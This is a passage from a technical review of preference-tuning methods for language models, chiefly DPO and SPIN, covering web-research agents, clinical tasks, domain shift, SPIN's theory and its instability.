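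When the DPO pairs used R1's correct answers as the preferred responses and the smaller model's wrong answers as the rejected ones, accuracy fell by five points. Cai and colleagues suggest that an already capable model learned little from this contrast. Another possible reason is that the answers also differed in style, so the model could reduce the DPO loss by learning to distinguish the two styles. But pairing a strong model's answers with a weak one's worked well for Olmo 3.

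DPO on the model's own attempts therefore added 3.7 points to SFT's gain of 3.9. It isn't clear how much of the DPO gain came from the rejected answers, because the team didn't try further SFT on the model's own correct answers. They also report no repeat runs.

Cai and colleagues don't give processor-hours, but their settings imply about 17,500 weight updates of eight examples for the best SFT run and 1,800 updates of 32 pairs for the best DPO run. The DPO stage needed no more text from R1, because the four-billion-weight model wrote its own pairs. For comparison, Fin-R1, a seven-billion-weight financial model, has a published accuracy of 76.0%. Its developers used SFT and then group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs no critic because it compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

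A model's mistakes can also be useful even when it can't produce a correct answer to pair with them. In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, an anonymous conference submission, a stronger model rewrites each wrong answer, and DPO then trains the original model to favour the correction. With 700 arithmetic problems and one 48 GB processor, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 83.1% to 88.6% on school mathematics when R1 made the corrections. Other results were mixed, including a fall from 30.0% to 26.7% on a set of competition problems.

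### How OffSeeker built its pairs

A web-research agent makes many decisions before it answers. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason, call a tool, use the result and repeat these steps until it could answer. The tools were web search, Wikipedia lookup, a page reader and a Python interpreter. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt.

The team first needed questions that a single search could not answer. Their program started from a list of nouns, searched the web for each, and collected obscure people, organisations and objects from the pages. It then mapped the connections between them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 turned these connections into questions with vague clues. One example in its instructions is to identify a supporting actor in a late-1980s science-fiction film who later directed a television movie nominated for a minor award. A last step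 removed clues that were too specific. This process produced 66,000 questions. On a sample of 5,000, DeepSeek-V3.1 made an average of 11.2 tool calls per question.

To generate the SFT data, proprietary models attempted the questions with the same tools. The team discarded trajectories with tool errors, wrong answers, invented search results or faulty logic, and kept about 33,000. A few thousand would have achieved much of the effect. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding obscure facts on the Chinese-language web, the model scored 19.7% after SFT on 2,000 examples and 24.2% after SFT on the full set.

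The SFT model then made several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept the pairs in which the preferred attempt had a strictly higher score. For example, if four attempts scored 9, 6, 6 and 2, three of the four pairs would remain, because the two 6s tie. This produced about 21,000 pairs, which must have come from at least 5,000 tasks, since each task gives at most four pairs.

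The amount of DPO training is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues describe one epoch in batches of 512 pairs, which would take about 41 updates, but they also say they selected the model after 200 updates, which would be nearly five epochs.

### Results against agents trained with reinforcement learning

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. GAIA tests general research tasks, BrowseComp is the English counterpart of BrowseComp-ZH, and Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult academic questions.

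| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT and DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| WebExplorer 8B, reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| WebSailor 32B, reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | not reported |
| WebSailor-V2 30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
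| WebSailor-V2 30B, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

DPO improved OffSeeker by 1.0 to 3.9 points on all six benchmarks in the study. The individual gains are small. On the 103 GAIA questions the team used, 3.9 points means four more correct answers. But DPO also improved the versions of OffSeeker with 4 and 14 billion weights on both benchmarks where the team tested them, so chance is a less likely explanation.

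Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent doesn't need expensive online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker matched some agents that used it. It beat WebExplorer on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three, and it roughly matched the much larger WebSailor 32B. But WebSailor-V2 scored far higher than OffSeeker, and reinforcement learning added 7 to 16 points to its SFT scores. Other agents gained less from reinforcement learning. DeepDive 9B, for example, improved by three points on one benchmark and hardly changed on two others. These agents differ in their base models and data, so the table can't show which training method is better.

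### What offline and online training cost

DPO can train offline on a fixed set of trajectories, while online reinforcement learning has the agent run new searches throughout training. To measure the difference, Zhou and colleagues ran 50 steps of GRPO on an 8B model, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each. The search fees came to about $350. Each step took 20–30 minutes on 64 Nvidia H20 processors, or 1,100 to 1,600 processor-hours in total. At $2 per processor-hour, the rate assumed for Olmo 3 on different processors, the computing would cost $2,100 to $3,200, more than the search fees.

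The paper puts the search cost of its own method at zero, but this covers only training, not collecting the trajectories. If the 33,000 SFT trajectories averaged 11.2 tool calls each, collecting them took about 370,000 calls, not counting discarded attempts. By comparison, the $350 spent on searches in the GRPO test paid for about 350,000 of them. Offline training saves the most when a developer can download existing trajectories or reuse the same ones for many runs.

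Chen and Yuille (2026) compared the two approaches more directly in *Agentic-DPO*, using the same base model and expert trajectories. At each step of an expert trajectory, the model in training generates four candidate actions. The program discards any that match the expert's action, then uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected answer and the expert's action as the chosen one. It never carries out the candidate actions, so training needs no live tools. The loss also includes an SFT term to keep the expert's action from becoming less likely.

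On a retail customer service benchmark, a nine-billion-parameter model completed 21.7% of tasks after SFT, 41.4% after this form of DPO and 40.0% after GRPO, averaged over three runs. DPO matched GRPO without the online attempts that GRPO needs during training. However, the method assumes that any action different from the expert's is worse, which is wrong when a task has several good solutions.

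### Clinical tasks and physicians' labels

*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, by Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), is a peer-reviewed comparison in which physicians supplied or checked some of the labels. The team deliberately used fewer than 5,000 training examples per task, because a single hospital rarely has more. Each table cell lists the results for the original model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT and DPO. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.

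| Task | Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 300 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Medical exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising hospital notes (out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
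| Judging whether the message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

For Mistral's choice of who should answer, the abstract gives 0.52 after SFT and the main text 0.58. Either way, DPO helped.

GPT-4 wrote the infection cases, and three physicians checked and edited them. One physician labelled all the patient messages. The exam questions came with answers, and physicians graded the models' replies. The summaries had no expert labels. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and scored the results, and Llama 2 wrote the rejected summaries.

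SFT was enough for infections, where an explicit rule required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO helped most when the criteria were harder to state. Savage and colleagues propose that SFT strengthens simple word associations while DPO's contrasting examples teach more complex patterns, but they did not test this explanation. On the message tasks, the rejected answer was just the other option, so it added no information to the physician's label. DPO must have either made better use of the same labels or benefited from the extra training.

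The rejected answers also needed no further expert work in any of these tasks. DPO did require extra computing time. On a single Nvidia A100, a thousand steps for the infection task took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For summaries, they took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO.

A later clinical study had much less success with DPO. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained a medical model with eight billion weights on records from a Chinese hospital and held out 821 of the 8,201 records for testing. After SFT, they applied DPO to 1,678 cases, many of them rare or easily confused. Accuracy in choosing a treatment method rose from 73.8% to 75.0%, but the share of answers with at least one correct initial diagnosis fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. A second epoch of DPO reduced treatment-method accuracy to 12%.

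The choice of cases may have contributed, because many pairs may have differed little in quality. The SFT model had made only one error in the fields that the team checked in at least 700 cases, and none in another 300. GRPO had the best average accuracy, 77.1% compared with 76.7% for SFT. But when two specialists reviewed 100 cases, they preferred the SFT model's answer in 51% of comparisons, GRPO's in 26%, and the plan in the patient's record in the rest. The specialists often disagreed, and they did not review DPO's answers.

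### When the training and target domains differ

A developer may have preference data for one kind of text but need a model for another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested three such shifts: from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from answering engineering questions to answering cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with SFT, DPO, ORPO, PPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

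They compared training only on the original domain with three ways of adapting to the new one. Two used SFT examples from the new domain, either mixed with the original examples or in place of them, and kept the original preferences. The third, pseudo-labelling, created preferences for the new domain by using Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the new prompts as the chosen ones and the existing human answers as the rejected ones.

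The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to human-written ones. To score diversity, the team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning. A score of zero would mean that they all had the same meaning.

| Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Reddit only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
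| SFT, Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| DPO, Reddit only | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| GRPO, Reddit only | 62.6% | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on Reddit | 87.7% | 68.5% | 0.21 |
| SFT, pseudo-labelled news | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| DPO, pseudo-labelled news | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07 |
| GRPO, pseudo-labelled news | 87.2% | 80.2% | 0.25 |

In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the DPO and GRPO models did equally well on news. DPO's win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit posts to news, while GRPO's fell by four, because DPO had improved much more on Reddit posts. The larger drop therefore doesn't support their conclusion that DPO specialises too much in its original domain.

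The choice of adaptation mattered more than the training method, and pseudo-labelling worked best. Most of its benefit came from using news articles. When the 70B model summarised Reddit posts instead, DPO's news win rate was only 62.9%. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled news data, still tens of thousands of examples, gave 77.1%, almost as good as the full set. The win rates probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5-nano preferred the 70B model's summaries to the human ones in 96.5% of a sample of pairs, so a student that copies the larger model's style will score well.

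The loss of diversity was easy to see in the summaries. After DPO on pseudo-labelled data, the model began its summaries of articles about food, a Greek island and football with "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argued or described. Such phrases appeared in about 10% of its summaries, similar to the 70B model's rate, and in 0.2% of those by the model trained on Reddit. This may be acceptable in a summarising tool, but it is a serious fault in a model meant to offer different ideas.

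Moving the DPO model trained on engineering answers to cooking questions seemed to cause almost no loss in performance until the team told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum. The model's win rate then fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, it had mostly discussed smoke and the risk of fire.

On the safety task, DPO undid much of Olmo 3's improvement from SFT. After SFT on the 70B model's answers, 95.6% of Olmo 3's replies to prompts about violence were safe. After DPO on pairs with the same chosen answers, the share fell to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. The team did not establish the cause, but the result is a good reason to test the SFT model separately and keep it if the DPO model performs worse.

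## SPIN: learning from demonstrations by self-play

The preference pairs described so far all relied on some way to decide which answer was better, such as a human judge, a scoring model, a reference answer or the size of the model that wrote it. Many developers have only demonstrations, which they have already used for SFT. SPIN makes preference pairs from just the demonstrations and the model, using the demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones.

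Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a game in which a language model plays against an earlier version of itself. They took the idea from board-game programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned through self-play in the 1950s, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, reached superhuman strength the same way.

### One iteration of the game

The opponent is the model from the end of the previous iteration, and its role is to write answers that resemble the demonstrations. The main player is the model in training, which learns to tell the opponent's answers from the demonstrations. An iteration has three steps:

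1. The old model writes one answer to every prompt in the set of demonstrations.
2. A program pairs each of these answers with the demonstration for the same prompt, and training on the pairs produces a new model that favours the demonstrations.
3. The new model becomes the opponent, and the next iteration starts with its answers.

In the first iteration, the opponent is the SFT model, whose answers are often easy to tell from the demonstrations. Later opponents produce better answers, so the two become harder to tell apart.

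One prompt in the 2024 experiment was a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton, England. The demonstration answer starts with a disclaimer about lacking current data and gives buses as historically the most popular choice. The SFT model's answer was that 55% of commuters drive and 23% use public transport, but these figures were probably made up. After self-play, the model's answer also began with a disclaimer about lacking recent figures, and it described the city's buses, trains and ferries without giving percentages.

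### From the game to the loss

The main player does not sort answers by writing a verdict. It gives each answer a score $f(x,y)$, and training tries to widen the average gap

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big]$$

where $y$ is a demonstration and $y'$ is the old model's answer to the same prompt. Without a limit, training could widen this gap forever by pushing the scores of the old answers towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore apply $-\log\sigma$ to the gap, as in the loss for reward models, so that there is little left to gain once the gap is large.

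The next opponent should write answers that the main player scores highly, but without moving far from the old model $\pi_t$. It should therefore maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\times\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

This is the objective of reinforcement learning with a reward model, except that $f$ replaces the reward and $\pi_t$ replaces the reference model. The solution therefore has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, and the new probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$.

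So far the game has two things to train, a scorer and a writer. Chen and colleagues merge them by allowing only scores of the form

$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

With this score, $e^{f/\lambda}$ equals $\pi/\pi_t$. Multiplying by $\pi_t$ leaves $\pi$, so the model that has learned to tell the answers apart is already the best next opponent. Each iteration then needs only one loss:

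$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

### How SPIN relates to DPO

This is the DPO loss for a pair in which the demonstration is the chosen answer, the old model's answer is the rejected one, and the old model is the reference. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for this kind of training, calls the two losses identical. Its version of SPIN keeps the reference model frozen during each iteration, then copies the newly trained weights into it. A developer with working DPO software therefore only needs to add code that generates answers and updates the reference model.

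Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the methods fundamentally different. DPO trains once on a fixed set of judgements, whereas SPIN is designed to repeat its training. The theory behind SPIN also allows any convex, decreasing loss, and SPIN matches DPO only when it uses the logistic loss above.

SPIN treats the demonstration in each pair as better than the model's own answer, and nobody checks whether it is. Zeng and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the demonstrations are of high quality. But if the model's answer is equally good, SPIN still trains against it.

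Because the reference model changes between iterations, SPIN's constant λ limits how far the policy drifts within one iteration, whereas DPO's β limits its drift from the SFT model. Nothing in SPIN's loss limits the total drift over several iterations.

The loss measures how training changes the log-probability of the demonstration relative to that of the old model's answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old model gives a demonstration a log-probability of −120 and its own answer −60, and training moves these to −115 and −66. The log-ratios are +5 and −6, so at λ = 0.1 the margin is 1.1 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.29. The new model is still $e^{49}$ times as likely to produce the old answer as the demonstration, but later iterations continue training from this point.

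Zeng and colleagues also derive SPIN from inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward model from demonstrations and then trains the policy to maximise that reward. SPIN drops the separate reward model, as DPO does when learning from preferences. They expect the longer procedure, with a separate reward model, to generalise better but to need more memory and more generated text.

### Where training stops

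Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about SPIN. Both compare the old model with $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of answers from which the demonstrations come.

The first theorem is that SPIN has nothing left to learn if and only if the two distributions match. If $\pi_t=\pi_{\text{data}}$, then $\pi=\pi_t$ minimises the loss for every λ ≥ 0. If $\pi_t\neq\pi_{\text{data}}$, another model has a lower loss than $\pi_t$ for some λ.

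The first half holds because, when the distributions match, every pair is equally likely to occur with its two answers swapped. A new model that separates a pair by a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31 on that pair but 1.31 on the swapped pair. The average, 0.81, is higher than the 0.69 it would get by not changing.

For the second half, the proof considers a model that matches the demonstrations exactly. As λ rises from zero, this model's loss first falls at a rate proportional to

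$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_t)+\text{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\text{data}})$$

which is positive whenever the distributions differ. For a small enough λ, the matching model therefore has a lower loss than the old one.

The second theorem gives the result of an ideal iteration with the logistic loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

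Answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the old model's output become more likely, and the others become less likely. Pan and colleagues later derived the same formula for DPO. In SPIN, the old model is both the reference and the source of the rejected answers.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The demonstrations contain A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but the old model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. When a demonstration is paired with an answer from the model, the chance that the demonstration is A and the model's answer is B is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. So if a pair contains both A and B, the odds are 16 to 1 that A is the demonstration.

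The loss is lowest when the margin between the two answers equals the logarithm of these odds. That margin is λ times the change in the log of A's odds against B. With λ = 1, training multiplies A's odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, and the model reaches the target of 80% in one iteration. With λ = 2, training multiplies A's odds by only 4, the square root of 16, so each answer ends up with a probability of 50%. In the next iteration, the odds that A is the demonstration are 4:1, so A's odds double and its probability rises to about 67%.

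| λ | A at the start | After one iteration | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 49% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 20% | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The bottom row poses a problem for the theory, because Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their first three iterations. An ideal iteration multiplies the model's distance from the target, measured in log-odds, by $1-1/\lambda$. At λ = 0.1 this factor is −9, so every iteration would overshoot the target and leave the model nine times as far away on the other side. Only values of λ above 0.5 bring the model closer to the target.

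Real training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, which may be why the published run didn't swing back and forth like this. The theorem describes SPIN's goal, but it doesn't explain why the method worked with the settings Chen and colleagues chose. It also assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution exactly. Stability is also a practical concern. When Zeng and colleagues reran SPIN, a second iteration made the model much worse. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger λ as the model approaches the demonstrations, and they raised it to 5 for their last iteration.

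### The ceiling set by the demonstrations

AlphaGo Zero could surpass human players because its games were scored by the rules of Go. SPIN scores a model's answers by how closely they resemble the demonstrations, so the best possible model writes answers just like them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the model can perform. If the demonstrations contain mistakes, a fully trained model reproduces them at the same rate.

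*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), which proposes a successor to SPIN, notes that the best possible solution to the SFT loss, like SPIN's, matches the demonstrations exactly, but that reaching it usually takes a very large number of good examples. Any advantage of SPIN over SFT therefore has to come from getting closer to the same target with limited data. One plausible reason it might do so is that SPIN, unlike SFT, lowers the probability of specific things the model tends to write.

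*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes the ceiling more precisely. It shows that SPIN with a linear loss minimises the total variation distance between the model and the demonstrator, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all answers. In the two-answer example, this distance starts at 0.6. SPIN with a logistic loss can be seen as minimising a KL divergence instead. Neither measure can fall below zero, and the paper concludes that more iterations alone can't keep making a model more capable.

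The ceiling applies directly to the model's answers and only indirectly to its test scores. A model that imitates good explanations of one subject may also improve at subjects the demonstrations don't cover. The theorems don't predict how large that improvement will be.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a target that changes during training could remove the ceiling. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide for an open-source training library, applies this idea to school mathematics. The current model writes several answers to each problem, a rule picks the better one, and the model trains on the result using the DPO loss. A fixed set of demonstrations no longer limits the model, but the developer needs a rule that can identify better answers. This method is much closer to online DPO than to the original SPIN, which needs no such rule.

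### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT on UltraChat200k. They drew 50,000 prompts at random from the same dataset and used only the first exchange of each dialogue. The model generated one answer to each prompt in every iteration.

The first iteration used 50,000 pairs. Later ones used 100,000 because the team paired each demonstration with two rejected answers, one new and one from the previous iteration. The formal algorithm, however, uses only the latest answers. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) treats the averaging over two iterations as a form of regularisation, a restraint that makes training steadier.

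Each iteration lasted two epochs, with batches of 64 pairs. Over four iterations, this comes to 200,000 generated answers and about 10,900 weight updates.

The table shows the average score on six standard benchmarks, the individual scores on three of them, and the MT-Bench score. GSM8K tests school mathematics, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

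| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | not reported |
| SPIN, first iteration | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, second iteration | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, third iteration | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
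| SPIN, fourth iteration | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not reported |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | not reported |

SPIN raised the average benchmark score by five points, while another epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered it by almost one. Nearly four-fifths of the gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where scores rose by 12 and 11 points. The MMLU score fell slightly, so there is no sign that the model gained general knowledge. It may have got better at using what it already knew, which would fit the view that SFT on reasoning traces mostly brings out existing abilities.

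Results on other tests were more modest. By the third iteration, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.4% on a causal reasoning test and from 49.6% to 51.2% on a test of logical fallacies, but fell from 96.0% to 94.4% on questions about sports. Chen and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the smallest of these changes could be due to chance.

The team also tested whether new opponents were necessary. Training longer on the first iteration's pairs helped for about two epochs, then added little, and never reached the second iteration's score. This suggests that answers from a new opponent help, although the second iteration also had twice as many pairs.

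The gains shrank with every iteration, from 2.66 points to 0.19. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model reaching its limit, but some of the slowdown may come from the training settings. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, and both changes hold the model closer to its previous version.

The limit set by the demonstrations probably does not explain the slowdown, because the seven-billion-weight model's improvement slowed while its answers were still worse than those of GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that wrote the UltraChat dialogues. GPT-3.5-turbo scores 7.94 on MT-Bench in a table by Tunstall and colleagues, compared with 6.78 for SPIN.

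In one published example, a prompt gave two different addresses in the German city of Bonn and asked whether they were the same place. The starting model and the model after one iteration both answered yes. After two iterations, the model correctly answered no. Another prompt asked how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compared with those of its neighbours. The demonstration contained a disclaimer about lacking recent data and a suggestion to look up official statistics. After three iterations, the model had learned to open with a similar disclaimer, but it then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gave growth rates of 2.3% and 2.8%. It had no means of looking up the report or the figures.

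### SPIN against DPO on 62,000 pairs

The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint as SPIN and was trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs. SPIN was half a point behind it after one iteration, 0.8 points ahead after two, and 1.9 points ahead after four, without any new prompts or preference labels.

SPIN used more training than DPO to reach this result. It trained for two epochs on 50,000 pairs, then for two epochs on 100,000 pairs in each of three more iterations, so it processed 700,000 pairs, counting repeats. Tunstall and colleagues trained their DPO models for one to three epochs on 62,000 pairs, which is at most 186,000 by the same count. SPIN's first iteration, at 100,000, is closer to that amount, and after it DPO still had a small lead.

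The averages also depend on the version of the test software. According to its download page (UCLA-AGI, *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter0*), the first iteration's model averaged 62.37 on a public leaderboard, compared with 60.80 in the published experiment. That 1.6-point difference is larger than the gap between SPIN and DPO after either of the first two iterations. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) say in the notes to their code that scores vary between versions but the trend stays the same. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one table than across publications.

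For chat, the evidence doesn't favour either method. Tunstall and colleagues' SFT model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and their final Zephyr model, with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, scored 7.34, a gain of 0.70 points. Chen and colleagues measured 5.94 for their starting model and 6.78 after SPIN, a gain of 0.84. Neither team compared the two methods on MT-Bench from the same starting point.

DPO can also improve a model already trained with SPIN. Chen and colleagues trained the model from the fourth SPIN iteration for two epochs with DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 54.9 to 60.1, while its GSM8K score fell by one point. They report a new average of 64.05, but the six scores they list average 64.7, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. Both figures are higher than the average before DPO, so the preference pairs added something that the demonstrations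 had not supplied.

### Does SPIN save data?

Chen and colleagues state that SPIN improves a model without additional human-annotated data. This is accurate in that SPIN needs no new labels, but it does not mean that 50,000 demonstrations are enough to train a model like theirs.

The starting model had already trained on all 200,000 dialogues in UltraChat200k, including those that supplied SPIN's 50,000 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can further improve a model using demonstrations it has already trained on, but not how well the method would work for a developer who had only 50,000. A direct test would compare a model trained with SFT and then self-play on the same 50,000 examples against one trained with SFT on all 200,000. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* later made a similar comparison.

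The demonstrations came from ChatGPT, which wrote both sides of the conversations that Ding and colleagues collected. SPIN doesn't need a stronger model during training, but in this experiment it trained a small model to imitate a larger one. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the demonstrations as human-annotated and the model's task as distinguishing its own answers from human ones.

This matters for a developer whose demonstrations come from physicians or lawyers. Their writing may differ from a model's answers in many superficial ways, such as length, abbreviations and punctuation. SPIN uses the same loss as DPO, so it could exaggerate these experts' habits just as DPO exaggerated bold headings. The 2024 experiment can't show how serious this would be.

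Evidence on smaller sets is limited to the first iteration. Chen and colleagues trained for one epoch on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 examples, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The average score improved as the sets grew, whereas further epochs of SFT had barely raised it. More demonstrations therefore help SPIN, and at this stage they are more useful for self-play than for further SFT. But all three runs began from a model already trained on all 200,000 dialogues, and even the smallest run used more examples than many specialist projects have. Savage and colleagues' clinical tasks, for example, had between 300 and 4,500.

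Anyone repeating the experiment needs to check which version of the starting model they are using. Chen and colleagues note that the developers have since replaced the public checkpoint, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-full*, with one trained under a new configuration. The older version generated the team's answers, so a new model trained with them would be learning from rejected answers it had not generated. The team also replaced the first datasets it released because they contained errors.

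### Computing time

SPIN needs fewer labels but more computation. Chen and colleagues trained all of the model's weights on one machine with eight 80 GB Nvidia A100 processors.

| Iteration | Writing answers | Training | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.45 hours | 4.32 hours | 46 |
| Second, third and fourth, each | 1.45 hours | 8.64 hours | 81 |
| All four | 5.8 hours | 30.2 hours | 288 |

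At $2 per processor-hour, the rate assumed for Olmo 3 on newer processors, the whole run would cost about $580. Writing the answers took a sixth of the time, and most of the rest went to training on the doubled datasets of the later iterations. Tunstall and colleagues' runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 processor-hours, so four iterations of SPIN needed at least four times as much computing as one of those typical runs. This comparison doesn't count what it took to produce the UltraFeedback answers and scores.

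The first iteration produced more than half of the total gain and used about a sixth of the processor-hours. A developer can therefore run one iteration, test the model on separate examples from the field, and run another only if the first one helped.

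## Why SPIN becomes unstable, and three repairs

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SPIN's gains shrank with every iteration but never turned into losses. In later reruns, performance eventually fell. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, a team from Nanjing University and Alibaba ran SPIN for five iterations on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, starting from the Zephyr SFT model. The average score on ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 41.14 after the third iteration, then slipped to 40.62 after the fifth. The same group reports a similar decline in *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where the score on a slightly different set of benchmarks peaked at 48.25 after the third iteration and was 47.26 after the fifth.

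These declines are small and probably partly due to chance. Several scores match exactly, so the two papers seem to share one SPIN run up to the third iteration. But by the fifth iteration, SPIN scores 22.9 on IFEval (a test of following exact instructions) in one paper and 11.8 in the other.

SPIN's stability may also depend on which iterations' answers it trains on. Chen and colleagues used answers from the two latest iterations, while the rerun in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used only those from the latest. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* reports a separate test that used both sets. In that test, SPIN's average over four benchmarks on Qwen3-4B rose steadily over three iterations, from 64.0 to 64.8.

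### A training signal that fades

When the model's answer matches the demonstration word for word, the two log-ratios in SPIN's loss cancel for any policy. The margin is then 0, the loss is 0.693, and no change to the weights can reduce it. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and Wang and colleagues both attribute SPIN's instability to this. They argue that as the model's answers approach the demonstrations, all policies become equally good under the loss, which then no longer constrains the model.

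The argument is right for a single pair of identical answers, but not for a model that merely writes answers of the same kind as the demonstrations. Such a model's answer to a prompt usually differs from the demonstration, and a policy that moves away raises its average loss (from 0.69 to 0.81 in the earlier example). The average loss would be the same for every policy only if SPIN's loss were linear. Wang and colleagues write SPIN's loss as the difference between two losses, one for each answer. That version also becomes constant when the distributions match, but Chen and colleagues used a different loss.

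Short answers can match the demonstrations word for word, which long answers almost never do. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to writing spreadsheet formulas. At first, 71% of the formulas that the model wrote for training matched the demonstrations exactly, rising later to 76%. Another 12% gave the right result in a different form, and SPIN's loss would train the model against those. Even so, training did not collapse. The share of exact matches on formulas from outside the training domain rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four iterations and then stayed near 69%.

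The signal can also fade because the model has already learned to tell the answers apart. The SPIF paper reports that the size of the gradient fell rapidly during SPIN training, from about 10,000 to about 0.0001. A likely cause is the weight in the DPO update, which approaches zero once the policy separates a pair by a wide margin. The answers can't have become more alike, because the pairs stay fixed within an iteration.

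### Higher reward, lower probability

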